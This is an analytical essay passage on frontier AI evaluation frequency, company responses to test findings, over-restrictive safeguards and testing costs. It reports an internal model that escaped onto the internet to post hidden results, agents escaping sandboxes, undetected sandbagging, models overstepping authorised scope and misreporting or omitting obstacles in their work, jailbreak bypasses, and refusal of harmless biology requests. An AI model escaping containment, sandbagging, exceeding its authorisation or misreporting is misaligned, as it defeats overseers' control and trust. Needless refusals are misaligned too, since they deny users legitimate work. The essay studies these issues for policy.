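The Belfer Center study by Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler covers 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The team narrowed them down in steps:

1. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.
2. The team classed 211 of these as adverse. Each concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might pose a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks.
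3. The team had set criteria for significant risk in advance, and 179 findings met them.
4. For 154 of the 179, or 86%, the team found no specific and proportionate response that the company had made public.

That leaves 25 findings with such a response in three and a half years. The study documents some government policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but binding action in only one case.

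The study counts a company as having responded only if it made a specific change, such as a new safeguard or an access restriction, described it publicly and explicitly credited the finding. This avoids counting changes the company would have made anyway, but it also leaves out fixes that companies don't announce. Suppose an institute privately tells a company about a prompt that gets its chatbot to plan an attack on a power grid. The company blocks the prompt within a week but never mentions it. When the institute publishes its report a month later, the study will count the finding as one without a response.

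Some real fixes probably fall into this gap. In its account of Astra's safeguards, OpenAI describes internal and external attacks on the model and says it re-runs jailbreaks (techniques for getting past safeguards) from earlier rounds to check that they are still blocked, but it doesn't say who found each one. A company may also have found a problem itself before an outsider reported it. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps 519 evaluations that developers cite in 75 system cards and classes 68% of them as internal, so a study of outsiders' reports covers a minority of the testing that companies say they rely on.

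So 14% is a lower bound on how often companies respond, and the true rate could be several times higher. In the earlier example, acting on a result removed half the harm and the best interval was six months. If an outside institute ran those tests and the company acted on only some of its findings, the best interval would be longer:

| Share of the 154 findings that companies quietly fixed | Overall response rate | Best testing interval |
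|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 16 months |
| A quarter | 35% | 10 months |
| Half | 57% | 8 months |
| All | 100% | 6 months |

These figures treat every finding as equally likely to get a response, although companies may be quicker to fix the most serious ones.

The study doesn't vary how often anyone tests, so it can't show whether companies would treat extra findings the same way as existing ones. A company might ignore the fourth report of a problem as it ignored the first three, or the fourth might embarrass it into acting. To find out, researchers would need to compare models tested at different intervals, and to know when each test took place, when testers told the company and when a fix started working.

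### Seven interventions and how long they took

Some of those dates are available for the better-documented cases of 2025 and 2026. The table's last column covers whether more frequent testing would have led to earlier action.

| Case | What prompted it | What the company did | Time taken | Sooner with more frequent tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Tests before release | Launched with stronger safeguards against weapons misuse | Safeguards ready at launch | No |
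| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Assessment before release | Treated the model as High in cybersecurity | Safeguards ready at launch | No |
| An internal OpenAI model, disclosed July 2026 | Incident in internal use | Withdrew it, improved safeguards, redeployed it internally | At least 10 weeks from incident to disclosure | Possibly, with tests during internal use |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Outside report of a safeguard bypass, then a government order | Suspended the model and added a classifier | Order 3 days after release; 19 days offline | By three days at most |
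| GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026 | Tests before release, and an incident with other models | Delayed work, strengthened safeguards, limited access | 27 days from first warning to release | Only for internal use |
| OpenAI's training pause, September 2026 | Incident during training | Stopped training, attacked its own systems, fixed the flaws | 11 days | Yes, with earlier tests of containment |
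| GPT-6.1 Astra, September to November 2026 | Tests before release | Shelved it and later released GPT-6.2 Astra | About seven weeks | Only by saving development time |

None of the seven began with a scheduled retest of a released model, or with a company noticing how its customers were using one. This is only weak evidence against scheduled retests, because companies seem to run few of them and would have little reason to announce a small problem they found and fixed.

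OpenAI did re-run some tests on GPT-6 Astra after releasing it. On 22 September, 19 days after the release, it added Astra's results on updated versions of its alignment evaluations to the model's system card, according to the card's change log (OpenAI, 2026). The same day, it corrected the model's scores on a health benchmark because it had set up the original test wrongly. The log entries report new results but no new safeguards. They do show that a company can retest a released model within weeks when it has improved a test.

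### Safeguards that were ready at launch

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which required stronger protection against weapons-related misuse and theft of the model's weights. The company could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need these safeguards, though it had not established that it was. OpenAI took a similar precaution in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having High capability in cybersecurity.

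In both cases the model had its new safeguards from the day the public could use it, so retesting it sooner could not have led to earlier safeguards. Retesting the previous model might have been more useful. If a developer can't rule out a danger in its new model, it may have only narrowly ruled out that danger in the previous one, and a better tool could have made the older model cross the threshold without anyone noticing.

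GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's next cyber threshold, Critical, just under seven months after GPT-5.3-Codex. On 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra would reach that level, and it delayed parts of the model's development and release while it gathered evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

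Human experts then directed the model at well-protected software. It broke out of a browser's sandbox, which is meant to keep a web page from affecting the rest of the computer. It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September and released it two days later.

OpenAI therefore acted on an uncertain result and confirmed it afterwards. This is much easier before release, when a false alarm delays the launch by a few weeks and no customer loses a product. By release, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first.

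Testing earlier checkpoints of Astra might have led OpenAI to protect its internal work sooner. That would have mattered because OpenAI was also guarding against the model taking unauthorised actions during development. But earlier testing would not have changed what the public could do with Astra, since nobody outside OpenAI could use the model until the safeguards were in place.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that one of those safeguards, the company's monitoring, could miss Astra deliberately underperforming in evaluations when testers pushed it to do so. A reassuring score in a retest would therefore be harder to trust, although the result doesn't show that Astra hides its abilities without being instructed to.

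### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. Three days later it suspended both. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the suspension to US export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the models. The government imposed the controls after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

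Over the next two and a half weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks harmful requests. Anthropic says it stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users got Fable 5 back on 1 July.

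Testing more often would have made almost no difference here, because the order came only three days after the release. Repeating a dangerous-capability evaluation would not have helped either, because Amazon had found a hole in the safeguards, and Anthropic already knew what the underlying model could do. Longer testing of the safeguards by more outsiders before launch might have found the hole. Anthropic has since promised designated government partners early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards.

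The Belfer Center study may not count this case, since Amazon is not a government institute, a university or an evaluation organisation. That is another reason to be careful with the 86%. However, Anthropic shut the model down because the government ordered it to keep foreign nationals out, so the case is not a good example of a company responding to outsiders voluntarily.

### From GPT-6.1 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra

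OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model was not good enough at staying within the scope of what users had authorised or at telling them what kind of work it had done. Both are failings of behaviour rather than newly discovered dangerous capabilities. Customers could still buy another model from the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares with the new Sol model.

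GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists new assessments of its biological, chemical and cyber capabilities and of its ability to speed up AI research. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which quotes the card at length, reports that OpenAI found the new model behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. This resembles the second of the two failings that had kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market. The comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, the last Astra model on sale, so they don't show how much OpenAI improved on the shelved version.

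The tests also led to changes just before launch. Both GPT-6.2 models had become easier to jailbreak, so OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse. thezvi thought this only partly made up for the lost resistance to jailbreaks. OpenAI also limited the version with fewer cyber refusals to a smaller group of approved users.

Outside testers disagreed about how dangerous the new model was. OpenAI's own biology tests showed little change from GPT-6 Astra, Sequitur Research found large improvements, and SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses. In cybersecurity, Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra, while AISI placed the model at the frontier. The disagreement had little effect on what OpenAI had to do, because OpenAI already applied its High biological safeguards and Critical cyber safeguards. It would matter far more for a model just below a threshold.

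Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for hazards, provides an independent check on the safeguards. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a single attempt to jailbreak GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds 1.4% of the time for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones. These rates are low, but attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, 24 of them would give about a 50% chance of at least one harmful biological answer. Blocking accounts after repeated attempts would reduce that chance, so the safeguard's effectiveness also depends on how quickly the developer notices those attempts.

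More frequent testing would not have protected customers any sooner in this case, because GPT-6.1 Astra never reached them. Testing more of its checkpoints during training might have exposed the two failings sooner and saved OpenAI some work.

### Two incidents inside OpenAI

OpenAI withdrew an unreleased model after an incident rather than a test, according to *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. Staff had told the model to keep its benchmark results private, but it hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. OpenAI took the model down, recorded other cases of misbehaviour, improved the safeguards and put it back into internal use. The public learned of the incident at least ten weeks after it happened, and until then other companies running similar models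 had no warning from OpenAI's experience.

In September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and set teams of AI agents to attack its own research systems. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents escaped from restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet by exploiting mistakes in OpenAI's services and previously unknown flaws in open-source software. OpenAI patched the flaws, told the software's maintainers about them, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October.

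Of the seven cases, this one is the best argument for more frequent testing. Some of those weaknesses had probably been there for a while, and OpenAI found and fixed many of them within 11 days of deciding to look. If it had run the same exercise in August, it could have fixed some of them before the September incident, although it might not have caught the error the model used. But the exercise tested OpenAI's containment, and repeating dangerous-capability evaluations on a product already on sale would not have revealed the same flaws.

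### Fast responses and missing ones

When companies did respond, they often took only weeks. Fable 5 was back after 19 days, Astra's release came 27 days after the first warning, and OpenAI resumed training after 11 days. The earlier calculations assumed a three-month response lag, so moving from six-monthly to monthly tests halved the time attackers had an unprotected chatbot. With a three-week lag, the same change would cut that time from about 5.2 months to 1.4, or by more than 70%.

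It would be a mistake to plan on three weeks, though, because in these cases either a government had intervened or the company was holding back a model or training run that it badly wanted to continue. Both create pressure to finish a fix. A routine finding about a product that is selling well creates much less pressure, and the company can keep selling while it considers the matter. Many of the Belfer Center's 154 findings may be of this routine kind.

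State laws add little pressure on companies to act. Transformer reports that a single AI Science Advisor reviews the summaries that California receives under SB 53. The adviser can refer a worrying summary to the attorney general, but even the governor can't legally compel the company to act on it. The attack on Hugging Face may not have counted as an incident that companies must report under the state laws. New York's financial regulator will be able to write more detailed rules once the state's RAISE Act takes effect in 2027.

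In the Fable 5 case, the federal government got a model withdrawn the same day by using export controls, which it could apply without any law about AI testing. The controls were aimed at foreign nationals, but every American user lost access to the model too.

### Deciding on the response in advance

If more frequent tests produce more findings, a company needs a way to decide which ones to fix first. Anthropic is drafting a framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that would score each jailbreak on four criteria:

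- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many different kinds of attack it makes possible;
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

The Amazon technique would probably have scored low on the first, because Anthropic found that other models could do the same things. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start adding preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, and a programme through which outside researchers can submit jailbreaks. OpenAI has its own round-the-clock response programme and says it is working with industry partners on a common rating system.

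A framework like this would help most when testers report many findings. Without one, work on minor jailbreaks could delay the fix for a dangerous one. The framework would help less with a disputed result such as Sequitur's, where the uncertainty is about what the model can do rather than how to get past its safeguards.

Companies can also prepare for a positive result in advance. OpenAI has not concluded that any of its models meets its Critical threshold for biology, but thezvi quotes its plan to analyse four representative scenarios to design safeguards for that level. If some of that work is finished when a model crosses the threshold, the response lag will be shorter, however often the company tests.

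### Weights that nobody can recall

All the interventions in the table worked because the company still controlled the model. Anthropic could add a classifier to Fable 5 because every request passes through systems it runs. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control. Suppose 10,000 people download the weights, and two months after release a test shows that the model can help plan attacks on water utilities. The developer can publish a safer version, take down the old files and ask the companies that host the model to add filters, but the 10,000 copies will still work as before. Anyone with a copy can also fine-tune it to remove its refusals.

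Open-weight models also limit what a developer can achieve by restricting a closed one. When Anthropic examined the Amazon report, it found that all eight other models it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, which is from a family of open-weight models. Anthropic had an interest in showing that Fable 5 posed no special danger, but others can easily check its claim. If it is right, suspending Fable 5 didn't stop anyone from getting that kind of help.

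For more advanced abilities, restricting a closed model can still buy time. AISI estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. Combining that range with the earlier chatbot example, which had a three-month response lag, shows how long a new safeguard would work before attackers could get the same ability from an open-weight model:

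| Testing interval | Mean time until the safeguard works | Time left if open weights are 4 months behind | Time left if they are 7 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7.5 months | None | None |
| 3 months | 5.25 months | None | 1.75 months |
| 1 month | 3.75 months | 0.25 months | 3.25 months |

On these numbers, a company that tests every six months will on average finish its safeguard after the ability has become freely available. Monthly testing would give it between a week and three months of useful protection. The table probably overstates this advantage for abilities that come from a new tool, because published software that makes a closed model better at hacking may also improve open-weight models straight away.

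A late finding can still help defenders. Astra used two previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI reported to the software's maintainers. Once the maintainers fix them, users are protected against attacks through those flaws by any model, open or closed. Hospitals and utilities could similarly use a retest of an open-weight model to decide which weaknesses to repair first. There are fewer such fixes in biology, since a new vaccine takes much longer to prepare than a software patch.

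The developer of an open-weight model has to make its main safety decision before release, so it needs a much larger buffer than a company that can act later. In the earlier example, outsiders raised a chatbot's score by two points a month, and a company that tested it every six months needed a buffer of 15 points. If the same company published the weights and people used them for two years, it would need a buffer of 48 points. A developer that can't show a buffer that large could sell access to the model first and publish the weights later. That would give it time to see how much outsiders can raise the score, and give defenders time to fix the flaws the model finds.

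## Safeguards that may not have been needed

A developer that leaves a large buffer below a capability threshold, or adds safeguards before it is sure a model has crossed the threshold, will restrict some models that would never have helped anyone cause severe harm. Counting those cases would require knowing which models had crossed their thresholds, and developers often don't know.

Anthropic and OpenAI acted on uncertain evidence when they strengthened the safeguards for Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on important tests, so Anthropic "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could automate a cyberattack from end to end.

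Under Anthropic's policy at the time, a model needed stricter safeguards if it reached a threshold or if the company had not yet established that it was far enough below, so every uncertain model got them. Suppose a developer has ten uncertain models, each with a 30% chance of being over the threshold. About seven of them won't need the safeguards, but if the developer leaves them off all ten, it will release about three dangerous models without them. Because it doesn't know which models are dangerous, it has to restrict all ten to be sure of covering those three.

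Such a designation isn't strictly a false positive, because the developer says only that it is uncertain. But the effect is the same for a customer whose harmless question gets blocked.

Acting early may also have given Anthropic useful practice, even if Opus 4 never needed its safeguards. Anthropic said that launching the model under ASL-3 let it develop and refine the protections before it needed them. By August 2026, the company believed that Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help with biological weapons.

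Some precautions barely affect users. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but said this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. It had already promised to publish a report on sabotage risk for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Writing these reports gives the company's staff more work but doesn't block any user's requests.

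### Novices in a laboratory

The best public evidence on whether the biology safeguards of mid-2025 were needed is the randomised trial by Hong and colleagues. Half of the novices in the trial could use AI models, including Claude Opus 4 with its safety classifiers turned off, so the trial tested roughly what a novice could have done if Anthropic had launched the model without those classifiers. Novices with AI were no more likely to complete the core sequence of tasks than those with only the internet (5.2% compared with 6.6%).

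This weakens the case for the safeguards. Anthropic says the ASL-3 deployment standard mainly defends against people with fairly modest resources and expertise. If the models of mid-2025 had turned beginners into competent virologists, the trial would probably have shown it.

The trial could easily have missed a smaller effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, but so few people finished that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a difference even if AI had doubled the odds of finishing.

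Other results from the trial suggest that AI did help somewhat. The team estimated a 1.4-fold gain and put the probability of some benefit at about 86%, though the interval around the estimate includes both a moderate handicap and a more than twofold improvement. For 21 of the 22 steps the team monitored, more people in the AI group completed the step. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with AI successfully grew cells, compared with 62.5% of those without. That difference was statistically significant, but it was one of many comparisons and excludes people who dropped out.

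The trial also differed from a real attack in ways that affect the result in both directions. Hong and colleagues provided a working laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. But the participants were new to both biology and using AI. They had four hours of training with the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. Models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task, and a trained biologist would have been more likely to notice these errors. The team warns against treating its results as a worst-case estimate.

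The trial is evidence that Opus 4's safeguards were unnecessary against untrained people working alone. It is much weaker evidence about people who already have laboratory skills, and it can't show that the stronger models companies have released since would be safe without such safeguards.

AI helped much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems, with or without access to models from roughly the same period. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also did better than experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken with the internet but without AI. Whether the 2025 safeguards were needed therefore depends partly on what would otherwise have stopped an attacker. AI could have helped a lot if the attacker lacked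 knowledge, but less if they lacked laboratory skills such as keeping cells alive.

Of the participants with AI, 89.6% also reported little difficulty getting information with dangerous uses, despite the models' safeguards. A safeguard might therefore be needed and still prevent very little. The study isn't a fair test of the ASL-3 protections, though, because only 11% of participants used Opus 4.

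Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, nine months after Anthropic released Opus 4. By then the company had moved on to Opus 4.6, so users may have faced unnecessary safeguards for most of the older model's useful life.

### What legitimate users lose

Anthropic's ASL-3 filters use classifiers to check requests and answers. They target extended help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, rather than single facts such as the formula for sarin. In tests, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this version also increased computation by 23.7% and refused another 0.38% of harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on its replacement, says that similar drawbacks made the first system less practical to deploy.

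The replacement adds about 1% to computing costs and refused 0.05% of harmless requests in a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic. Anthropic has called the overall cost of meeting the ASL-3 standard reasonable for the company.

An average over all traffic can hide a large burden on a few people. Suppose one harmless request in a thousand concerns advanced biology, and the system wrongly refuses only requests of that kind. A refusal rate of 0.05% across all harmless requests would then mean the system refuses half of the harmless requests about advanced biology.

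*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how often models refuse biology research requests. It uses 47 sets of three protein-design requests that differ mainly in the target. In one set, the requests are for proteins that bind to a human protein, a tuberculosis protein and a bacterial toxin, respectively. Across 19 models, refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. A third of the requests involved human proteins with no flagged biosecurity risk, so the strictest model must have refused more than four-fifths of those.

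The odds of refusal were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others, though the estimate is very uncertain because the study included so few models. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals carried the same safety code, so Weidener and colleagues attribute them mainly to the filters around the models, which Anthropic can change without retraining the models. The researchers work for an AI-for-science company and so have an interest in fewer refusals, but they gave every model the same requests.

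They also found that refusing more often didn't reliably make a model better at separating risky requests from harmless ones. They measured this with Youden's J, which here is the share of risky requests a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting risky requests, so on this test its extra refusals inconvenienced users without adding protection. Some refusals scored as correct may also be needless, since a scientist making an antidote might want a protein that binds to a toxin.

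Some laboratories let a model direct a chain of programs that predict a protein's structure, design a new protein and simulate it. If the model refuses any step, the whole job stops.

Fable 5 had much broader filters at launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked almost all biology queries, knowing that many would be harmless, and sent them to a less capable model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects outside testers' figures:

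| Tester or test | What happened to requests |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis's index of economically useful tasks | A weaker model answered about 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks | Fable 5 refused about 35% |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Fable 5 refused nearly 100% |

When a safeguard blocks a request, sending it to a weaker model can greatly reduce what the user loses. In Vals AI's test on graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when each refusal counted as a failure. A student with an ordinary science question would lose very little, but a specialist who needs the stronger model for a harder problem could lose much more.

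OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that the company's systems may also mistake legitimate security work for misuse and reroute it to GPT-5.2, though OpenAI expects this to affect a very small portion of traffic. As with Anthropic's averages, a security team needs to know what share of its own requests is affected. Some restrictions also came before any positive test result. OpenAI had judged GPT-5.2-Codex to be below its High cyber threshold, yet a VentureBeat article about the model quotes OpenAI as saying that security teams could run into restrictions when imitating attackers or analysing malware.

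### Access for verified users

Developers can reduce these losses by giving trusted users looser safeguards. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes OpenAI's scheme for security work, which the company announced alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI is building another for biology, and acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers. The biology programme is for selected institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI and pass checks on matters such as biosafety.

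Anthropic also exempts some users from its weapons classifiers after manually checking that their organisations are legitimate, comply with Anthropic's policies and protect information well. In September 2026 it introduced Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as the new Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards for approved security and biology work. At launch, only certain US organisations could use it.

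These schemes probably work best for large institutions that can pass the checks. Suppose a vaccine laboratory in Nairobi and a large American drug company both wanted Mythos 5.1's help in September 2026. The drug company might have gained access after some paperwork, while the Nairobi laboratory would have had to wait or use a weaker model, which could have delayed its work by months.

### Whether safeguards come off

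Anthropic said in 2025 that it might remove or adjust Opus 4's ASL-3 protections if further evaluation showed that the model was below the threshold. In its February 2026 policy review, Anthropic said it had improved those safeguards since introducing them, and it mentioned no case in which a later test had led it to remove them.

In August 2026 the company narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier. In its own tests, this cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. The change mainly helped students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed off limits.

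Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced a similar change in cybersecurity. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding tool, could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cyber filters. Part of the drop came from a new rule that lets people use the model to look for software vulnerabilities, not from more accurate filters.

Neither change followed a test showing that a model was less dangerous than Anthropic had thought. For Fable 5, the company rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained the classifier. It loosened Fable 5.1's cyber filters even though the underlying model had the strongest cyber capabilities of any model the company had released. Better filters can therefore reduce the harm from a needless safeguard without changing the designation.

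User complaints can have a similar effect. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced AI models without telling users when the restriction applied. After users objected, the company made the safeguard visible and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff". It also warned that users might get more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

Companies may find it easier to add a safeguard than to remove one. Anthropic accepted more false positives to block the Amazon technique, although it said the technique had only got Fable 5 to do routine defensive work. The company had set the model's filters to block many requests it believed were harmless, as a safety margin, and the technique had got only requests of that kind past them.

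If a company never removes safeguards in response to test results, more frequent testing can only add to them. In the earlier example of a safe chatbot with a 5% false-positive rate, two years of monthly tests would have a 71% chance of producing at least one needless safeguard. Testing every six months would reduce the chance to about 19%. If the company instead removed the safeguard after the next clean result, the chatbot would have a needless one only about 5% of the time on either schedule.

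Removing a safeguard after one clean result would be risky, because a test with a sensitivity of 0.8 misses a dangerous chatbot one time in five. The company could instead require three clean results in a row. If the tests were independent, a dangerous chatbot would pass all three only 0.8% of the time, while a safe one would pass 86% of the time. Three tests would take three months if run monthly and a year and a half if run every six months, so under this rule more frequent testing would end needless restrictions on honest users sooner.

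The rule works less well for a precautionary safeguard, because a developer needs evidence that the model is safely below the threshold before removing the safeguard. Anthropic's quick biology tests can no longer provide that evidence, so repeating them every month would leave the company just as unsure and the safeguards in place. Anthropic would need a more informative test, such as a larger laboratory trial with more skilled users.

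Outsiders can't easily provide that evidence using the public version of a model, because the filters block many of the questions they would need to ask. An evaluator who wanted to show that Fable 5's biology safeguards were unnecessary would first need unfiltered access from Anthropic.

### One missed catastrophe

Anthropic accepted Fable 5's false positives because it thought misuse in biology could be catastrophic. It also considered waiting for a more precise filter, which would have delayed the model's general release by weeks or months. The broad filter therefore benefited people who wanted the model for other work.

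Some invented numbers show why the argument is attractive. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer and its users $50 million a year, and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. Twenty needless safeguards would then cost $1 billion a year, a thousandth of the cost of one catastrophe. A safeguard that halves the risk would be worth its cost if the model's chance of causing a catastrophe without it were more than 1 in 10,000 a year.

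That calculation assumes the safeguard prevents a large share of the harm. If attackers can get the same help from an open-weight model, or can usually get past the filter, it might prevent only 1%. The yearly chance of catastrophe would then have to be more than 1 in 200 to justify the same cost. Someone who thinks the chance is about 1 in 1,000 should support the safeguard if it prevents a large share of the harm, but oppose it if it prevents only 1%.

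The argument also depends on the assumption that needless safeguards do only ordinary harm. Scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against, so their requests can look like an attacker's. A filter that delayed a vaccine during a pandemic could lead to many deaths, and one that stopped a hospital from finding a flaw in its network could help an attacker. These losses may be less likely than misuse, but anyone who counts unlikely catastrophes from misuse has to count those from safeguards too.

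Even if both assumptions hold, they support precautionary safeguards more directly than they support frequent testing. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked, so a monthly biology test that confirmed the danger would have added little protection. The same test could be far more useful for a model that scored just below the danger threshold and was released without those filters, since a new tool might later push it over.

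## What tests cost and the damage they have done

More frequent testing takes more staff time and computing power, and testers were short of both in 2026. Several tests that year also caused trouble for people outside them, and some testers then had to stop part of their work for weeks.

### Time and money

Some outside testers now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026). They often share a single connection to the model and reach its usage cap before they can finish a thorough test. Hacking tests have also grown, and they need so much computing power that good ones are becoming too expensive to build.

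In AISI's newest simulated network, Zero Energy, a model has to gain administrative control of a well-defended company's research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, while the newer GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168. Ten attempts by GPT-6 Astra would cost only about $4,300, but they would take almost 18 days if a usage cap forced testers to run them one at a time. SecureBio had only four working days with GPT-6 Astra before its release.

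Building the network took far longer than running it. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* (2026), and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. Both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed, so AISI would learn little by giving them the same test again. Running tests twice as often would roughly double the small cost of running them, but it would not produce new tests hard enough to be worth running.

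Zero Energy also shows that a better test can come well after a model's release. AISI published the result on 1 December, almost three months after GPT-6 Astra's release. OpenAI already treated the model as Critical in cybersecurity, so the finding probably made little difference to its safeguards.

Some realistic tests need expensive material. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. He would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments, so 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million. OpenAI also used 20 flaws when it rebuilt ExploitBench, but avoided this expense by choosing ones that were already public.

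Few testers have that much money. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that the US government's testing institute will receive about $10 million in 2026. That would buy 100 to 200 unpublished flaws if the institute spent it on nothing else. AISI has far more resources, with about 100 staff and £360 million in government backing.

More money would not solve the access problem. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers have to stay on good terms with companies because the companies give them access voluntarily. He thinks this is why testing periods are short and access is limited. Once a model is on sale, testers can pay for access like any other customer, but they still need the developer's permission to test it with its safeguards off.

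### Quick tests and slow trials

A laboratory trial can take longer than the gap between one leading model and the next. The novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues had eight weeks to complete their tasks, while a new model has recently taken the lead on Epoch AI's index about every seven weeks. Recruiting people and analysing the results adds more time. Anthropic says the results of an extensive laboratory trial it supported remain ambiguous, partly because newer models can come out before such a trial is finished.

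A company that promised fresh results every month could not include a trial like this. It would have to rely on quick automated tests, which are no longer enough to determine how dangerous Anthropic's models are in biology. The people who could run a better test would be busy with the monthly ones.

Late results can still be useful, but they are better for confirming a danger than for ruling one out. If a trial finds that a year-old model greatly helps novices make a virus, stronger models released since then probably help them at least as much. A trial that finds no benefit is much weaker evidence about the newer models.

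Testers could also use an occasional trial to calibrate the quick tests. They would give the written questions to the same models that the novices used and see which scores went with real help in the laboratory. A monthly score would then be a better guide to how much a model helps in practice, at least until models improved in ways the trial had not covered.

### How repeated use spoils a test

Reusing a test can leak its material into training data, which inflates later scores. A tester might publish a transcript that includes the questions, or a developer might log them and then train on them.

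Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that supplies AI data and tests, made a similar point in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. He said models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, learning the test itself and not the skill behind it. Scale has therefore held back the data for DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with the US government's testing institute. This slows the questions' spread but makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the test is any good.

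When every model scores 95% on a benchmark, the companies may have trained on it, as Amin Karbasi of Cisco told Axios, or the models may have become good at the task. Testers can only tell which by writing new questions, so testing more often means replacing the questions more often. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently than they would in ordinary use.

### Harm to people outside the tests

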